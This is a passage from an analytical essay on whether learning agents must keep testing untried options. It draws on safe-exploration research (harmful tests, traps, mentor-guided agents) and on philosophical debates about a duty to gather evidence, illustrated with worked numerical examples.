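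Some learners never settle on a policy. In *Death in Damascus*, the agent chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he expects to find it. The agent gets 10 if it avoids him and nothing if it doesn't. The best policy is to toss a fair coin, which gives 5 on average and is the only ratifiable policy. A learner that nearly always takes the better-looking option can't converge to choosing each city half the time. It comes to favour one city, does badly there as Death learns to expect it, and moves to the other.

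Bell and colleagues give a more realistic example with self-driving cars. To test whether careful driving is a good idea, we could have each car choose randomly every morning between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers wouldn't know which style a car was using that day, so they would treat it the same either way. Careful driving might look excellent in this test, because it prevents many accidents and makes journeys only slightly longer. But once people know that the cars are always careful, they may cut in front of them more often, which would make journeys much longer and remove some of the safety benefit.

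The random test correctly measures what happens when a car drives carefully without anyone expecting it, but not the effect of a policy that everyone knows about. To learn that, we would have to have the cars drive carefully long enough for other drivers to notice.

The auction agent learns to one-box because the predictor foresees its tests. In a round when it tests two-boxing, its program is certain to take both boxes, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets 5. When it takes one box, it gets 10. The agent therefore learns what it gets from each choice when the predictor expects that choice, whereas the random learner learns what it can gain by departing unexpectedly from its usual policy.

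Bell and colleagues call exploration "rigged" if a learner tries an action mostly when its policy is far from its usual one. They show that this can make the action look worse than it would alongside the usual policy. In the folk theorem, similar timing hides an opportunity to earn more by defecting. In Newcomb's problem, predictable tests can lead the agent to the policy that earns more. To decide whether a test is fair, we therefore need to know both whether it is correlated with what others do and whether we are asking about a single unexpected choice or a policy that others will come to expect.

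A learner that explores at random can also do better if it stops testing. If it tries two-boxing only finitely many times, its estimate for two-boxing need not become accurate. Bell and colleagues show that its final policy then has to meet only the weaker condition that all the actions it keeps taking have equal expected rewards. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, so the learner may take one box forever and get 10 per round. A learner that keeps testing by surprise can't settle on that policy.

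## Tests that do lasting harm

The auction agent tested option B seven times in a million rounds and lost only 3.5 points by doing so. In the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues, a bad test loses at most 1 point because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and only the present round counts.

The exact limit hardly matters. On the same timetable, the agent would test B ten times in a billion rounds. If it lost 10,000 on each test, it would lose 100,000 out of a possible 500 million, and that share would keep shrinking. But this holds only if the harm from each test eventually ends. Oesterheld and colleagues allow an agent's choices to affect its later options and rewards, so a test can make every later round worse.

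### One test that spoils option A

In an invented case, option A gives a reward of 0.9 per round until the agent first takes B, and 0.2 in every round after that. Option B always gives 0. An agent that always takes A gets 0.9 per round.

An agent that meets the requirement ends up near 0.2, if its class contains "take B, and expect 1" and "take A, and expect 0.2":

1. No option ever pays more than 0.9. An agent that doesn't overestimate must therefore estimate less than 1 in infinitely many rounds, and in all of these "take B, and expect 1" outpromises it.
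2. To cover that hypothesis, the agent must take B infinitely often, and so at least once.
3. After the first time, no option pays more than 0.2, so the agent's long-run average can't be higher than that. It can't be lower either, because "take A, and expect 0.2" always keeps its promise.

Suppose the auction has "take A, and expect 0.9" first on its list and "take B, and expect 1" second. The agent then takes B in round 22. In a million rounds it earns about 200,000, while an agent that always takes A earns 900,000. Testing less often doesn't solve the problem, because the first test causes nearly all the harm. An agent that waited until round 500,000 would earn about 550,000 in the first million rounds, but its average per round would still fall towards 0.2 afterwards.

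Ordinary regret does not include the loss because it holds the rewards on offer fixed. Given those rewards, A was the better option in every round after the test, and the agent nearly always took it. Measured by policy regret, the loss is about 0.7 per round.

But an agent that refuses to test can lose just as much. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell in advance which is which, so no agent can be sure of doing well.

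We can change our case in the same spirit. Suppose A yields 0.5 until the agent first takes B, and from then on yields 0.9 in the good world or 0.2 in the bad one. An agent that never takes B gets 0.5 in both worlds. If p is the probability of the good world, testing B once gives an expected long-run average of 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p), which is more than 0.5 if p is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. A patient Bayesian agent would test B above that figure but not below it. The requirement makes the agent test B even if p is one in a thousand, and I think this is the strongest practical objection to it.

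### Promises that can be broken only once

On AXRP, Oesterheld imagines that an AI system manages his money and someone threatens to report his online bank account unless the system pays $20. He could try to prevent such threats by announcing, and somehow proving, that the system will never pay.

A commitment like this can survive a few tests. If each threat costs the blackmailer $1, threatening is worthwhile only if the system pays more than one time in 20. A system that gives in a handful of times in a million rounds still deters him, unless he can work out when it will give in.

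A secret is different because a single disclosure can't be undone. Someone who earns 0.9 per round because people trust him never to talk, and 0.2 once he has talked, is in the same position as our agent. Talking in only a vanishing share of rounds doesn't help him, because the first disclosure lowers his earnings in every later round.

An agent can keep such a commitment and still meet the requirement by making B unavailable, since it can't be required to test an option it doesn't have. For example, it could destroy its only copy of the secret. But the requirement gives it no reason to do so, because destroying the copy brings no reward in the present round and later benefits don't count.

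Commitments can also be mistakes. Oesterheld points out that the blackmailer could commit to ignoring the announcement, and Filan adds that a race to commit first makes people decide when they know least. If nobody may ever test a commitment made that early, a mistake can become permanent.

### Agents that try everything

A general theorem shows that the danger extends beyond invented cases. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter study strongly asymptotically optimal agents, meaning agents that in any computable environment eventually do as well as anyone could from their current situation.

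The theorem assumes that in the real environment no course of action leads to nearly the highest possible reward forever ("No Heaven"). Under this assumption, with probability 1, every event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a particular computable plan for a set number of rounds would cause the event with at least some fixed probability.

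The proof first shows that the agent must try every such plan infinitely often:

1. Suppose the agent tries a plan nine times and never again, although it has endless opportunities.
2. There is another computable environment that is identical up to that point, but in which a tenth try would bring the highest reward forever.
3. The agent has the same experiences in both environments, so it doesn't make the tenth try in the second one either. By the No Heaven assumption, it keeps getting less there than it could have had, so it isn't asymptotically optimal after all.

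If each try of a dangerous plan has at least a one in a thousand chance of destroying the agent, the agent has at most a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 tries and at most a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving 10,000.

The agent can escape destruction only if opportunities for it stop arising. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call an agent without such opportunities incapacitated, and compare it to a patient in a mental hospital, where people could destroy themselves even with a pen. They prove a slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, in which the opportunities may continue but become rare.

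A BRIA doesn't have to be asymptotically optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But a similar argument works for any option that can destroy the agent in a single round. If a hypothesis keeps recommending that option and promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it infinitely often. If each test carries at least a fixed risk of destruction, the agent will almost certainly be destroyed. The hypothesis "Take B, and expect 1" plays the role of the imagined environment in the proof. An agent that gets nothing from then on can still meet the BRIA requirement, since it can estimate 0 and every promise it tests will fail.

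Cohen, Catt and Hutter mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. They think it reasonable for a Bayesian agent to stop exploring when it judges that exploring further isn't worth the risk.

### Trolls that punish experiments

Some options are harmless in ordinary use and harmful only as a test. Abram Demski describes one in his essay *Troll Bridge*, crediting all of the results to Sam Eisenstat. A traveller wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow it up if the traveller crosses "for a dumb reason". In the version for learners, exploring counts as a dumb reason.

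Another essay, *musings on exploration*, sets the rewards at 0.5 for staying, 1 for crossing safely and 0 for being blown up. A learner that starts out expecting little from crossing will cross only to explore. It gets 0 every time, so it never learns that it would get 1 if it crossed because it thought crossing was best.

The auction agent can get stuck in the same way. Suppose the troll counts a crossing as exploration when the winning hypothesis has too little to bid all it promises. If "stay, and expect 0.5" is first on the list and "cross, and expect 1" is second, the second hypothesis bids as soon as it has slightly more than 0.5. So the troll blows up the bridge at every test, seven times in a million rounds, and the agent earns about 0.5 per round. If we swap the two hypotheses, "cross, and expect 1" has an allowance of 1 after the first round, so it can bid its full promise in round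 2, and the agent crosses safely from then on.

Demski makes a similar point about ordinary learners, which cross if they start with a high enough estimate of crossing's value. So he doesn't find this version very interesting, and he sees nothing wrong with a learner that avoids an action that has harmed it every time.

Demski is more troubled by agents that reason about themselves. Such an agent can argue that if it had a proof that crossing is bad, it would cross only to explore or because its logic was inconsistent. In either case, the troll would blow up the bridge. So if there is a proof that crossing is bad, crossing is bad. It follows by Löb's theorem that the proof exists. The same theorem caused the trouble in the 5-and-10 problem. Demski claims that one kind of learning agent could cross safely for a long time, then find this proof and stop.

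"musings on exploration" calls the problem unfair, since someone could design a troll against almost any method of exploring. The troll prevents the learner from running a controlled trial, and we shouldn't expect a learner to do well without one. This seems a sound defence of learners that explore, but people sometimes behave like the troll. For example, a friend may forgive a promise broken in an emergency but not one broken to see what happens.

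### Counting later rewards

The obvious fix is to count the later harm against the test. On AXRP, Oesterheld mentions the simple case where everything resets after, say, ten rounds. The agent can then treat each *episode* of ten rounds as one decision and choose a policy for the whole episode.

If our invented case started afresh in this way, always taking A would earn 9 per episode, and taking B first would earn 1.8. A bad test would spoil one episode at most, so the theory's guarantees would hold for whole episodes. But this works only if the world starts afresh, and it doesn't for a patient who dies in a doctor's experiment, even though the doctor may get a new patient.

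Without fresh starts, hypotheses could promise the discounted total of all later rewards, as in the longer-sighted auction that Oesterheld sketches. With a discount factor of 0.9 and totals scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1, always taking A is worth 0.9. Taking B once and then A forever is worth 0.18. An accurate hypothesis about B would promise 0.18, so the agent would not have to test it. But the hypothesis "take B, and expect 1" promises more than 0.9, so the agent still has to test it and ends up near 0.2. Counting later rewards makes the record of the test more accurate, but the agent gets that record only after B has done its harm.

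The tests also lower the value of good plans by interrupting them. If testing a rival hypothesis makes the learner choose B in one round out of a hundred, the highest accurate promise for the hypothesis that recommends A falls from 0.9 to about 0.84, which makes it easier to outbid. This version of the auction is only a sketch and has no proven guarantee.

### Ruling out dangers beforehand

One could also leave dangerous hypotheses out of the class. If no hypothesis in the class ever recommends B, the agent can take A forever, and the theory's guarantees still hold relative to the remaining hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues describe similar research, in which the agent knows from the start either which actions cause a catastrophe or one policy that is completely safe.

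But someone has to know that B is dangerous before anyone has taken it. If they are wrong, the agent will never find out.

"musings on exploration" is optimistic that most real traps leave evidence elsewhere. For example, we can learn from small tests and models that firing a whole nuclear arsenal would be dangerous. A false fear would survive only if the feared act were the only way to refute it.

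A commenter on the essay partly disagrees, replying that whether something counts as a trap depends on how we divide up our uncertainty. Suppose one action leads to heaven with probability 0.7 and to hell with probability 0.3, while another leads to each with probability 0.5. If we treat the outcomes as random, the agent should take the first action, and there is no trap. If we instead assume that each action has a fixed result we don't know, the agent faces a trap, because no policy does well in every possible world. The commenter concludes that we can't expect to build an agent that will almost certainly deal with all traps, only one that chooses well given our own beliefs.

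### Asking instead of trying

A third approach lets the agent ask a *mentor*, someone who already knows how to act safely. In Plaut and colleagues' example, a human doctor oversees AI surgeons and takes over in difficult situations.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter designed an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. It lets a mentor make some of its choices, and does so more often when it expects to learn more from watching. Its starting beliefs leave only a finite amount to learn, so it defers to the mentor less and less.

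They tested Mentee in a simulated grid of 100 squares. Each square had a one in five chance of holding a trap, and an agent that fell into one lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help in about 7 per cent of steps. The experiment was small and the mentor knew every trap, so it illustrates the idea but is weaker evidence of how the method would work elsewhere.

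Mentee can still walk into a trap when it isn't exploring, if it wrongly believes the way is safe. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address this with an agent that plans for the worst. At 95 per cent pessimism, it considers descriptions of the world from the most probable down, stopping once they account for more than 95 per cent of its belief, and chooses the policy whose worst result among them is best. If it gives a 10 per cent chance to a single description in which B is a trap, it considers that description and avoids B. If it gives that description 4 per cent and all the rest to one in which B is safe, it ignores the danger. To guard against unlikely traps, designers must therefore make the agent more pessimistic, which makes it rely more on the mentor to discover anything new.

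Both agents are idealised, and no computer could run them exactly. Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves a guarantee for a simpler setting, with finitely many possible environments, each with finitely many situations. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many situations, but assume that what the agent learns in one roughly holds in similar ones. Their agent asks for help when a situation is unlike any it has seen. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), dealt with avoiding catastrophe but not with earning reward.

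| Proposal | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mentee | In the long run, does at least as well as the mentor; chance of asking goes to zero | The true environment and the mentor's policy are among those it considers |
| Cohen and Hutter | The same, and with high probability the agent is never the first to cause a given kind of event | The same, with enough pessimism for that kind of event |
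| Kosoy | Reward approaches the best possible | The mentor acts safely and sometimes takes the best action |
| Plaut and colleagues | Average shortfall from the mentor's reward and share of rounds with a question both go to zero | Similar situations call for similar actions |

Plaut and colleagues compare what their agent earns with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that falls into a trap can't count as successful. But learning may be slow. Their upper limit on the total shortfall over T rounds grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is roughly the number of features that determine how similar two situations are. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that limit averages about 0.03 per round with one feature and about 0.53 with ten.

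In our invented case, a mentor who always takes A would keep the agent's reward at 0.9. The agent would then fail the requirement of Oesterheld and colleagues, because it would never take B, and following a mentor's example doesn't count as testing B. The mentor's example also wouldn't help if B were better and the mentor had never tried it. In the version where a single test could raise A's reward from 0.5 to 0.9, the pessimistic agent would probably stay at 0.5 forever unless the mentor took B first.

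## Whether failing to test is irrational

An agent that never takes B may fail Oesterheld and colleagues' requirement, but that doesn't necessarily make it irrational. Philosophers have long argued about the more general question of whether a rational person has to look for evidence or only respond well to the evidence they already have.

The best-known rule on the subject is "Do not block the way of inquiry," which the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in the late 1890s. It appears in his *The Collected Papers* (1931) under the heading "The First Rule of Reason". Peirce derives it from the simpler rule that in order to learn, we must want to learn, and so must not be satisfied with what we already incline to think. He also held that we can never be absolutely certain about matters of fact. If we close a question for good, we may be wrong and have no way to find out.

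The Lyceum Institute's *C.S. Peirce on "Sham Reasoning"* (2024) reprints a passage in which Peirce complains about people who accept a method only after checking what conclusions it will lead to. He says scientists must submit to experiment before they know what it will show.

An agent that resolves to take A whatever happens violates the spirit of this rule, but the rule doesn't require the agent to test B today. Peirce also wrote that "living doubt is the life of investigation", and that inquiry must stop when doubt does. Boyd's *Levi's Challenge and Peirce's Theory/Practice Distinction* discusses the tension between these ideas, which the philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out in 1980. We should remember that we may be wrong about anything, but we can't inquire into one thing without treating others as settled.

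Peirce also thought that scientists should consider the cost of their experiments and that pure science has nothing to do with action. In practical matters he advised people to trust instinct and common sense. An agent that wants only reward from A and B isn't doing science in his sense, so his rule may not apply to it.

### Believing what the evidence supports

*Evidentialists* think a belief is justified if it fits the evidence the person has. In the exact version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism*, whether we are justified in believing something at a given moment depends only on whether the evidence we have then supports it. How we got the evidence, and whether we could easily have had more, makes no difference.

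The philosophers Richard Feldman and Earl Conee gave the standard defence of this view in 1985. Flores and Woodard, in *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering*, quote Feldman's later claim that questions about gathering evidence are "moral or prudential questions rather than epistemic questions", where "epistemic" means having to do with knowledge and justified belief. On this view, an agent that has never taken B can have fully rational beliefs and is at worst acting imprudently.

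Thomas Kelly argues for the same conclusion. Evidence that B pays more than A gives anyone a reason to believe that it does, whether or not they care about B. But only someone with a suitable goal, such as earning more, has a reason to find out what B pays. So if epistemic reasons don't depend on our goals, reasons to gather evidence aren't epistemic. Brian Hedden says that rationality doesn't require us to spend the rest of our lives reading Wikipedia, and Stewart Cohen thinks that anyone who demands further evidence for its own sake has confused rationality with curiosity.

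### Arguments for a duty to gather evidence

In 1983 Hilary Kornblith described a young physicist who can't bear criticism. A senior colleague raises a devastating objection to his theory, but he doesn't listen, so the objection never becomes part of his evidence, and his belief may fit the evidence he has. Kornblith thought we should still count the belief as unjustified, because it results from irresponsible conduct. An evidentialist can agree that the physicist behaved badly but deny that this makes his belief unjustified, since no other belief would fit his evidence better.

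In 1998, Richard Hall and Charles Johnson argued for a duty to seek more evidence. According to Flores and Woodard, they derived it from a more basic duty to believe truths. If we ought to have true beliefs, and more evidence would help us get them, we ought to look for it. Evidentialists deny the first premise, because they think our duty is to believe what the evidence supports, even when it is misleading. Flores and Woodard support some kind of duty to seek evidence, but they find this version implausibly strong and unlikely to persuade an evidentialist.

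They concede to their opponents that epistemic norms don't depend on a person's goals, but deny that reasons for gathering evidence always do. Some topics may matter whether or not we care about them, and taking a stance on a question may create a duty to look into it. They also argue that there is no deep difference between gathering evidence and responding to it. Both can take effort. We may not know what we would find in a second newspaper, but we often know that we could read one, and we are often wrong about what is in our own minds.

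Their main argument has two premises:

1. If we have a legitimate practice of criticising people epistemically for how they do something, we have reason to think that epistemic norms apply to it.
2. We have such a practice for how people gather evidence.

This criticism typically consists of trusting someone less as a source of information. Flores and Woodard give the example of Claire, who gets all her nutrition news from a single website that promotes fad diets. She reads there that she should put coconut oil in her coffee. In the example this is sound advice, although the site gives no good evidence for it. Claire believes it and sees no need to check. They expect us to trust Claire less on nutrition once we learn this, even though she is right. An agent that rates B below A without ever having taken B is in much the same position, even if B really is worse.

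An evidentialist can reply that Claire ignores evidence she already has, such as the obvious fact that other sources exist. Flores and Woodard answer that we would also criticise someone who had lived in a closed circle of like-minded sources for so long that they had no such evidence. An evidentialist can also reply that our criticism of these people is moral or practical rather than epistemic. But we trust an excellent gossip more about other people's lives, even though many people consider gossiping wrong, so we can criticise someone morally without criticising them epistemically.

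The examples leave out the risk of having to act to get evidence. Claire can read a second website without putting anything in her coffee, but the agent with options A and B can find out about B only by taking it, and may lose reward by doing so. Flores and Woodard say that other demands can outweigh a duty to gather evidence. If the expected loss from B outweighs the duty in every round, the agent can respect the duty and still never test.

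They also discuss Hank, an architect who does his calculations on an empty stomach. Breakfast would make his beliefs more reliable, but they don't conclude that there is an epistemic norm about breakfast. They say we criticise Hank for inquiring badly, such as by not checking his figures. Taking B is partly like eating breakfast, because it's an ordinary action with its own advantages and disadvantages. It's also partly like checking the figures, because it directly produces the evidence. Their argument doesn't clearly settle which similarity matters more.

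### When a duty may be left for later

Hedden's example of reading Wikipedia forever is less of a problem if the duty to gather evidence is what philosophers call *imperfect*. We ought to give to charity, for instance, but we may choose when, how much and to which charity. Stapleford (2013) uses this idea in *Imperfect epistemic duties and the justificational fecundity of evidence* to respond to Mark Nelson, who argued that we have no positive epistemic duties because our evidence at any moment supports endlessly many beliefs and we can't have a duty to form them all. Stapleford agrees that we may never have a duty to form any particular belief, but thinks we can still have imperfect duties.

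Like an imperfect duty, the coverage condition lets the agent choose when to test and test as rarely as it likes. But the agent must test every hypothesis that keeps outpromising it, whereas an imperfect duty would let it neglect some of them forever.

### Wanting to know

Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, starts from the norms of inquiry, which she calls *zetetic* norms after a Greek word for seeking. Her central norm is that if you want to figure out the answer to a question, you ought to take the necessary means to figuring it out. Under this norm, an agent that wants to know what reward B gives, and can learn it only by taking B, ought to take B.

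Friedman argues that the norm of inquiry conflicts with familiar rules about belief. Suppose you have an hour to count the windows of the Chrysler Building. Meanwhile, you could learn a great deal about the people walking past. Epistemologists normally say that you may always believe what your evidence clearly supports. But if you stop to form beliefs about the passersby, you will lose count, so the norm of inquiry forbids it. Friedman thinks that norms of inquiry are themselves epistemic, because they are rules for getting knowledge. The same set of norms would then both permit and forbid the same belief, so she would give up the claim that you may always believe what your evidence clearly supports.

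The step her opponents usually reject is that norms of inquiry are epistemic:

- Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, argues that they are more plausibly practical. There would then be no contradiction within epistemology, only an ordinary conflict between what we may believe and what we should spend our time on.
- *On instrumental zetetic normativity*, which is forthcoming in *Philosophical Topics*, disputes her account of what the instrumental norm demands.
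- Cao, in *Evaluative Epistemic Norms*, separates norms that guide inquiry from norms that evaluate beliefs, and would revise only the ones that guide inquiry.

Even if Friedman is right, the norm applies only to someone who wants to know the answer. An agent that cares about reward and isn't curious about B doesn't violate it by always taking A. Friedman considers a version of the norm that people could satisfy by no longer wanting to know, but replies that this won't help someone who has excellent reason to inquire. A promise of 1 with a thousand rounds to go may well be an excellent reason, but it is a practical reason, which an evidentialist can accept.

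Her example also gives a reason not to test too much. Someone counting windows has to ignore most of what they could learn, and an agent testing B can't test C in the same round.

### Faults in belief, choice and learning

Much of this disagreement is about which part of the agent we are judging. An agent that always takes A could be at fault in what it believes, what it chooses, or how it learns.

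Evidentialists and their critics can agree that if the agent is certain, without evidence, that B pays nothing, its belief is at fault. But the agent could correct this without taking B, by becoming less certain. It could also have good evidence from elsewhere that B pays nothing, just as nobody needs to touch a high-voltage line to learn that it is dangerous.

Now suppose that A pays 0.5 and that the agent, based on what it knows about the adviser, thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B always pays 1 and a 90 per cent chance that B always pays nothing. Testing B once loses 0.4 on average but raises the expected reward in each later round by 0.05, so the test is worthwhile if more than eight rounds remain after it. If 999 rounds would remain, an agent that doesn't test B gives up an expected gain of about 50 to avoid an expected loss of 0.4. That is a bad choice if the agent cares equally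 about all rounds, although there may be nothing wrong with its beliefs. If only five rounds would remain, it should take A.

A fault in the way of learning is harder to see, because two agents can make the same choices and learn very differently. With five rounds left, one agent takes A because it has worked out that a test wouldn't pay, and another takes A because it always does. The first would test if it had more time, but the second would not. The same comparison looks like this for several agents:

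| Agent | Belief about B | Choice of A | Way of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, without evidence, that B pays nothing | Unjustified | Best given that belief | Never finds out if it is wrong |
| Gives B a 10 per cent chance, always takes A with 999 rounds left after a test | May be justified | Imprudent | Never finds out about B |
| Gives B a 10 per cent chance, takes A because five rounds are too few | May be justified | Prudent | Would test if more rounds remained |
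| Took B 1,000 times, got nothing, now takes A for good | Justified | Prudent if B is unlikely to change | Won't notice if B improves |

An evidentialist may deny that anything in the last column is an epistemic fault. *Justification, Responsibility, and a Duty to Acquire Evidence* keeps the evidentialist account of when a belief is justified but adds a separate duty to acquire evidence. A person can therefore hold a justified belief and still be at fault for not seeking more evidence.

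Some philosophers instead judge a belief by the evidence *available* to the person, even if they haven't used it. Begby (2023), in *Opportunity Costs and Resource Allocation Problems*, describes this as a common compromise. This standard is easy to apply to Claire, since the other websites exist whether or not she reads them. How it applies to B is less clear. In the setting of Oesterheld and colleagues, B produces no reward in a round when the agent takes A, so that round contains no unused evidence about B's reward.

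The agent in the last row is the hardest case for a requirement of endless tests. Oesterheld and colleagues want an agent to have "some reason to reject" a hypothesis that promises more, which sounds evidentialist. But a thousand failures are an excellent reason by evidentialist standards, and under the requirement the agent must still keep testing. To defend the requirement, we would have to say that the fault lies in how the agent would respond if B changed. But the criterion can't fully capture that kind of fault, as the fixed policy that copied the auction's choices showed.

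### Whether a group can have the duty

If ten doctors share all their results, one of them can test a drug for the others, so it would be odd to say that all ten must test it. But if no single doctor has to test it, it's not obvious who is at fault when nobody does.

Jennifer Lackey's *The Duty to Object* (2018) discusses a similar problem. When someone in a conversation says something false, whether you ought to object depends partly on what the others do and on your social position. Lackey compares this with charity, where you may have to give less if others give more. She considers the view that such a duty belongs to the group and rejects a key part of it, but she finds the wider framework of imperfect duties useful. Applied to the doctors, that framework would mean that they must ensure somebody tests the drug, but it would not specify who.

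Members of a group may also owe each other help with their inquiries. Daniel Friedman argues in *Zetetic rights and wrong(ing)s* that inquirers have a right to aid, a right against interference, and a right to influence the course of inquiry. If so, a doctor who keeps the results of a test secret may be wronging the rest of the group, not just being unhelpful.

### Scientists who test the theory they favour

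In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer simulations to study groups whose members learn by acting on the theory they favour. He adapted a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. It works roughly like this:

1. Everyone knows how often method A succeeds. Method B is either slightly better or slightly worse, and each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that it is better.
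2. In each round, the scientists who think B is probably better use it for a fixed number of trials. The others use A and learn nothing new from their own work.
3. Each scientist sees the results of their neighbours in a network, and updates their belief by Bayes's rule.
4. If nobody thinks B is probably better any more, nobody uses it, and the group stays with A permanently.

Zollman compared groups of scientists who all see each other's results with groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist sees only two neighbours' results. The fully connected groups agreed faster but settled on the worse method more often.

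For example, suppose A succeeds half the time and B succeeds either 60 or 40 per cent of the time. Three scientists each try B ten times. The first is unlucky and gets three successes, and the other two get five each, which is no evidence either way. The table shows how strongly each scientist then believes that B is better. The last column covers the case where the second scientist sees everyone's results, but the first and third don't see each other's.

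| Scientist | Before the trials | If everyone sees all results | If the first and third have no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Second | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.75 |

If all three scientists see all the results, they all give up on B, and even if B is better, no one will ever find out. If the first and third have no contact, the third keeps using B. If B is better, the third's later results will probably convince the second to return to it, and the second's results can then persuade the first.

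In a 2010 paper, Zollman found that scientists with stubborn initial beliefs can protect a group in the same way, since they keep testing a method after others have dropped it. But when the scientists were stubborn and saw few of each other's results, they could disagree for so long that the group did badly. He illustrated the danger of early agreement with research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that the idea was largely right.

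In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor ran the model with many other parameter values. They found that limited communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning there are few scientists, few trials per round and little difference between the methods. In easier problems, fully connected groups are about as reliable and much faster.

How often a batch of trials misleads depends heavily on B's success rate. If B succeeds 50.1 per cent of the time and a scientist tries it 1,000 times, there is a 46 per cent chance that fewer than half the trials succeed. If B succeeds 60 per cent of the time, that chance is less than 2 per cent with only 100 trials. Since we seldom know in advance how hard a scientific problem is, the model is a poor basis for telling real scientists to communicate less.

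The criticism doesn't affect a more basic feature of the model, which is that the group can get stuck even when every scientist believes what their evidence supports and uses the method that looks best for the next round. An evidentialist would find no fault in anyone's beliefs. If just one member kept testing B from time to time and shared the results, the group would eventually learn whether B is better.

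### Waiting for someone else to test

Zollman's scientists don't think about the future. People who do may leave the testing to others. In 1999 the economists Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris analysed a group whose members divide their time between a safe option and a risky one, and can all see one another's results. Each member is tempted to *free-ride* by taking the safe option and learning from those who experiment. But a member who experiments now and gets good results may lead others to experiment more later, and can then learn from their results too. Bolton and Harris found that this makes members somewhat more willing to test, but the group still tests less than would be best for it.

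The example used earlier for Good's theorem can also illustrate free-riding. A pays 0.6, and B has a 30 per cent chance of always paying 1. Testing B once loses 0.3 on average and gains an average of 0.12 in each later round. Now suppose that a group can test B only in the first of six rounds, and everyone sees the result. The person who runs the test bears the whole loss, but every member gains an average of 0.6 over the five later rounds.

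Someone alone should therefore test, for a net gain of 0.3. In a group, each member would rather have someone else do it. If they all decide separately and use the same strategy, the equilibrium is for each to test with a probability that makes testing and waiting equally good:

| Members | Chance that each one tests | Chance that nobody tests | Net gain to the group from one test |
|---|---|---|---|
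| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 7% | 46% | 5.7 |

The larger the group, the more it would gain from a test, and the more likely it is that nobody runs one. No member makes a mistake, given what the others do, so it is hard to blame any one of them. The group could avoid the problem by choosing one member to run the test, perhaps by lot, and sharing the loss.

Oesterheld and colleagues' requirement would prevent free-riding in a different way, by not letting an agent count other people's tests as its own. But over endless rounds, all ten members would have to test B for themselves, and if it proved worthless, all ten would have to keep testing it.
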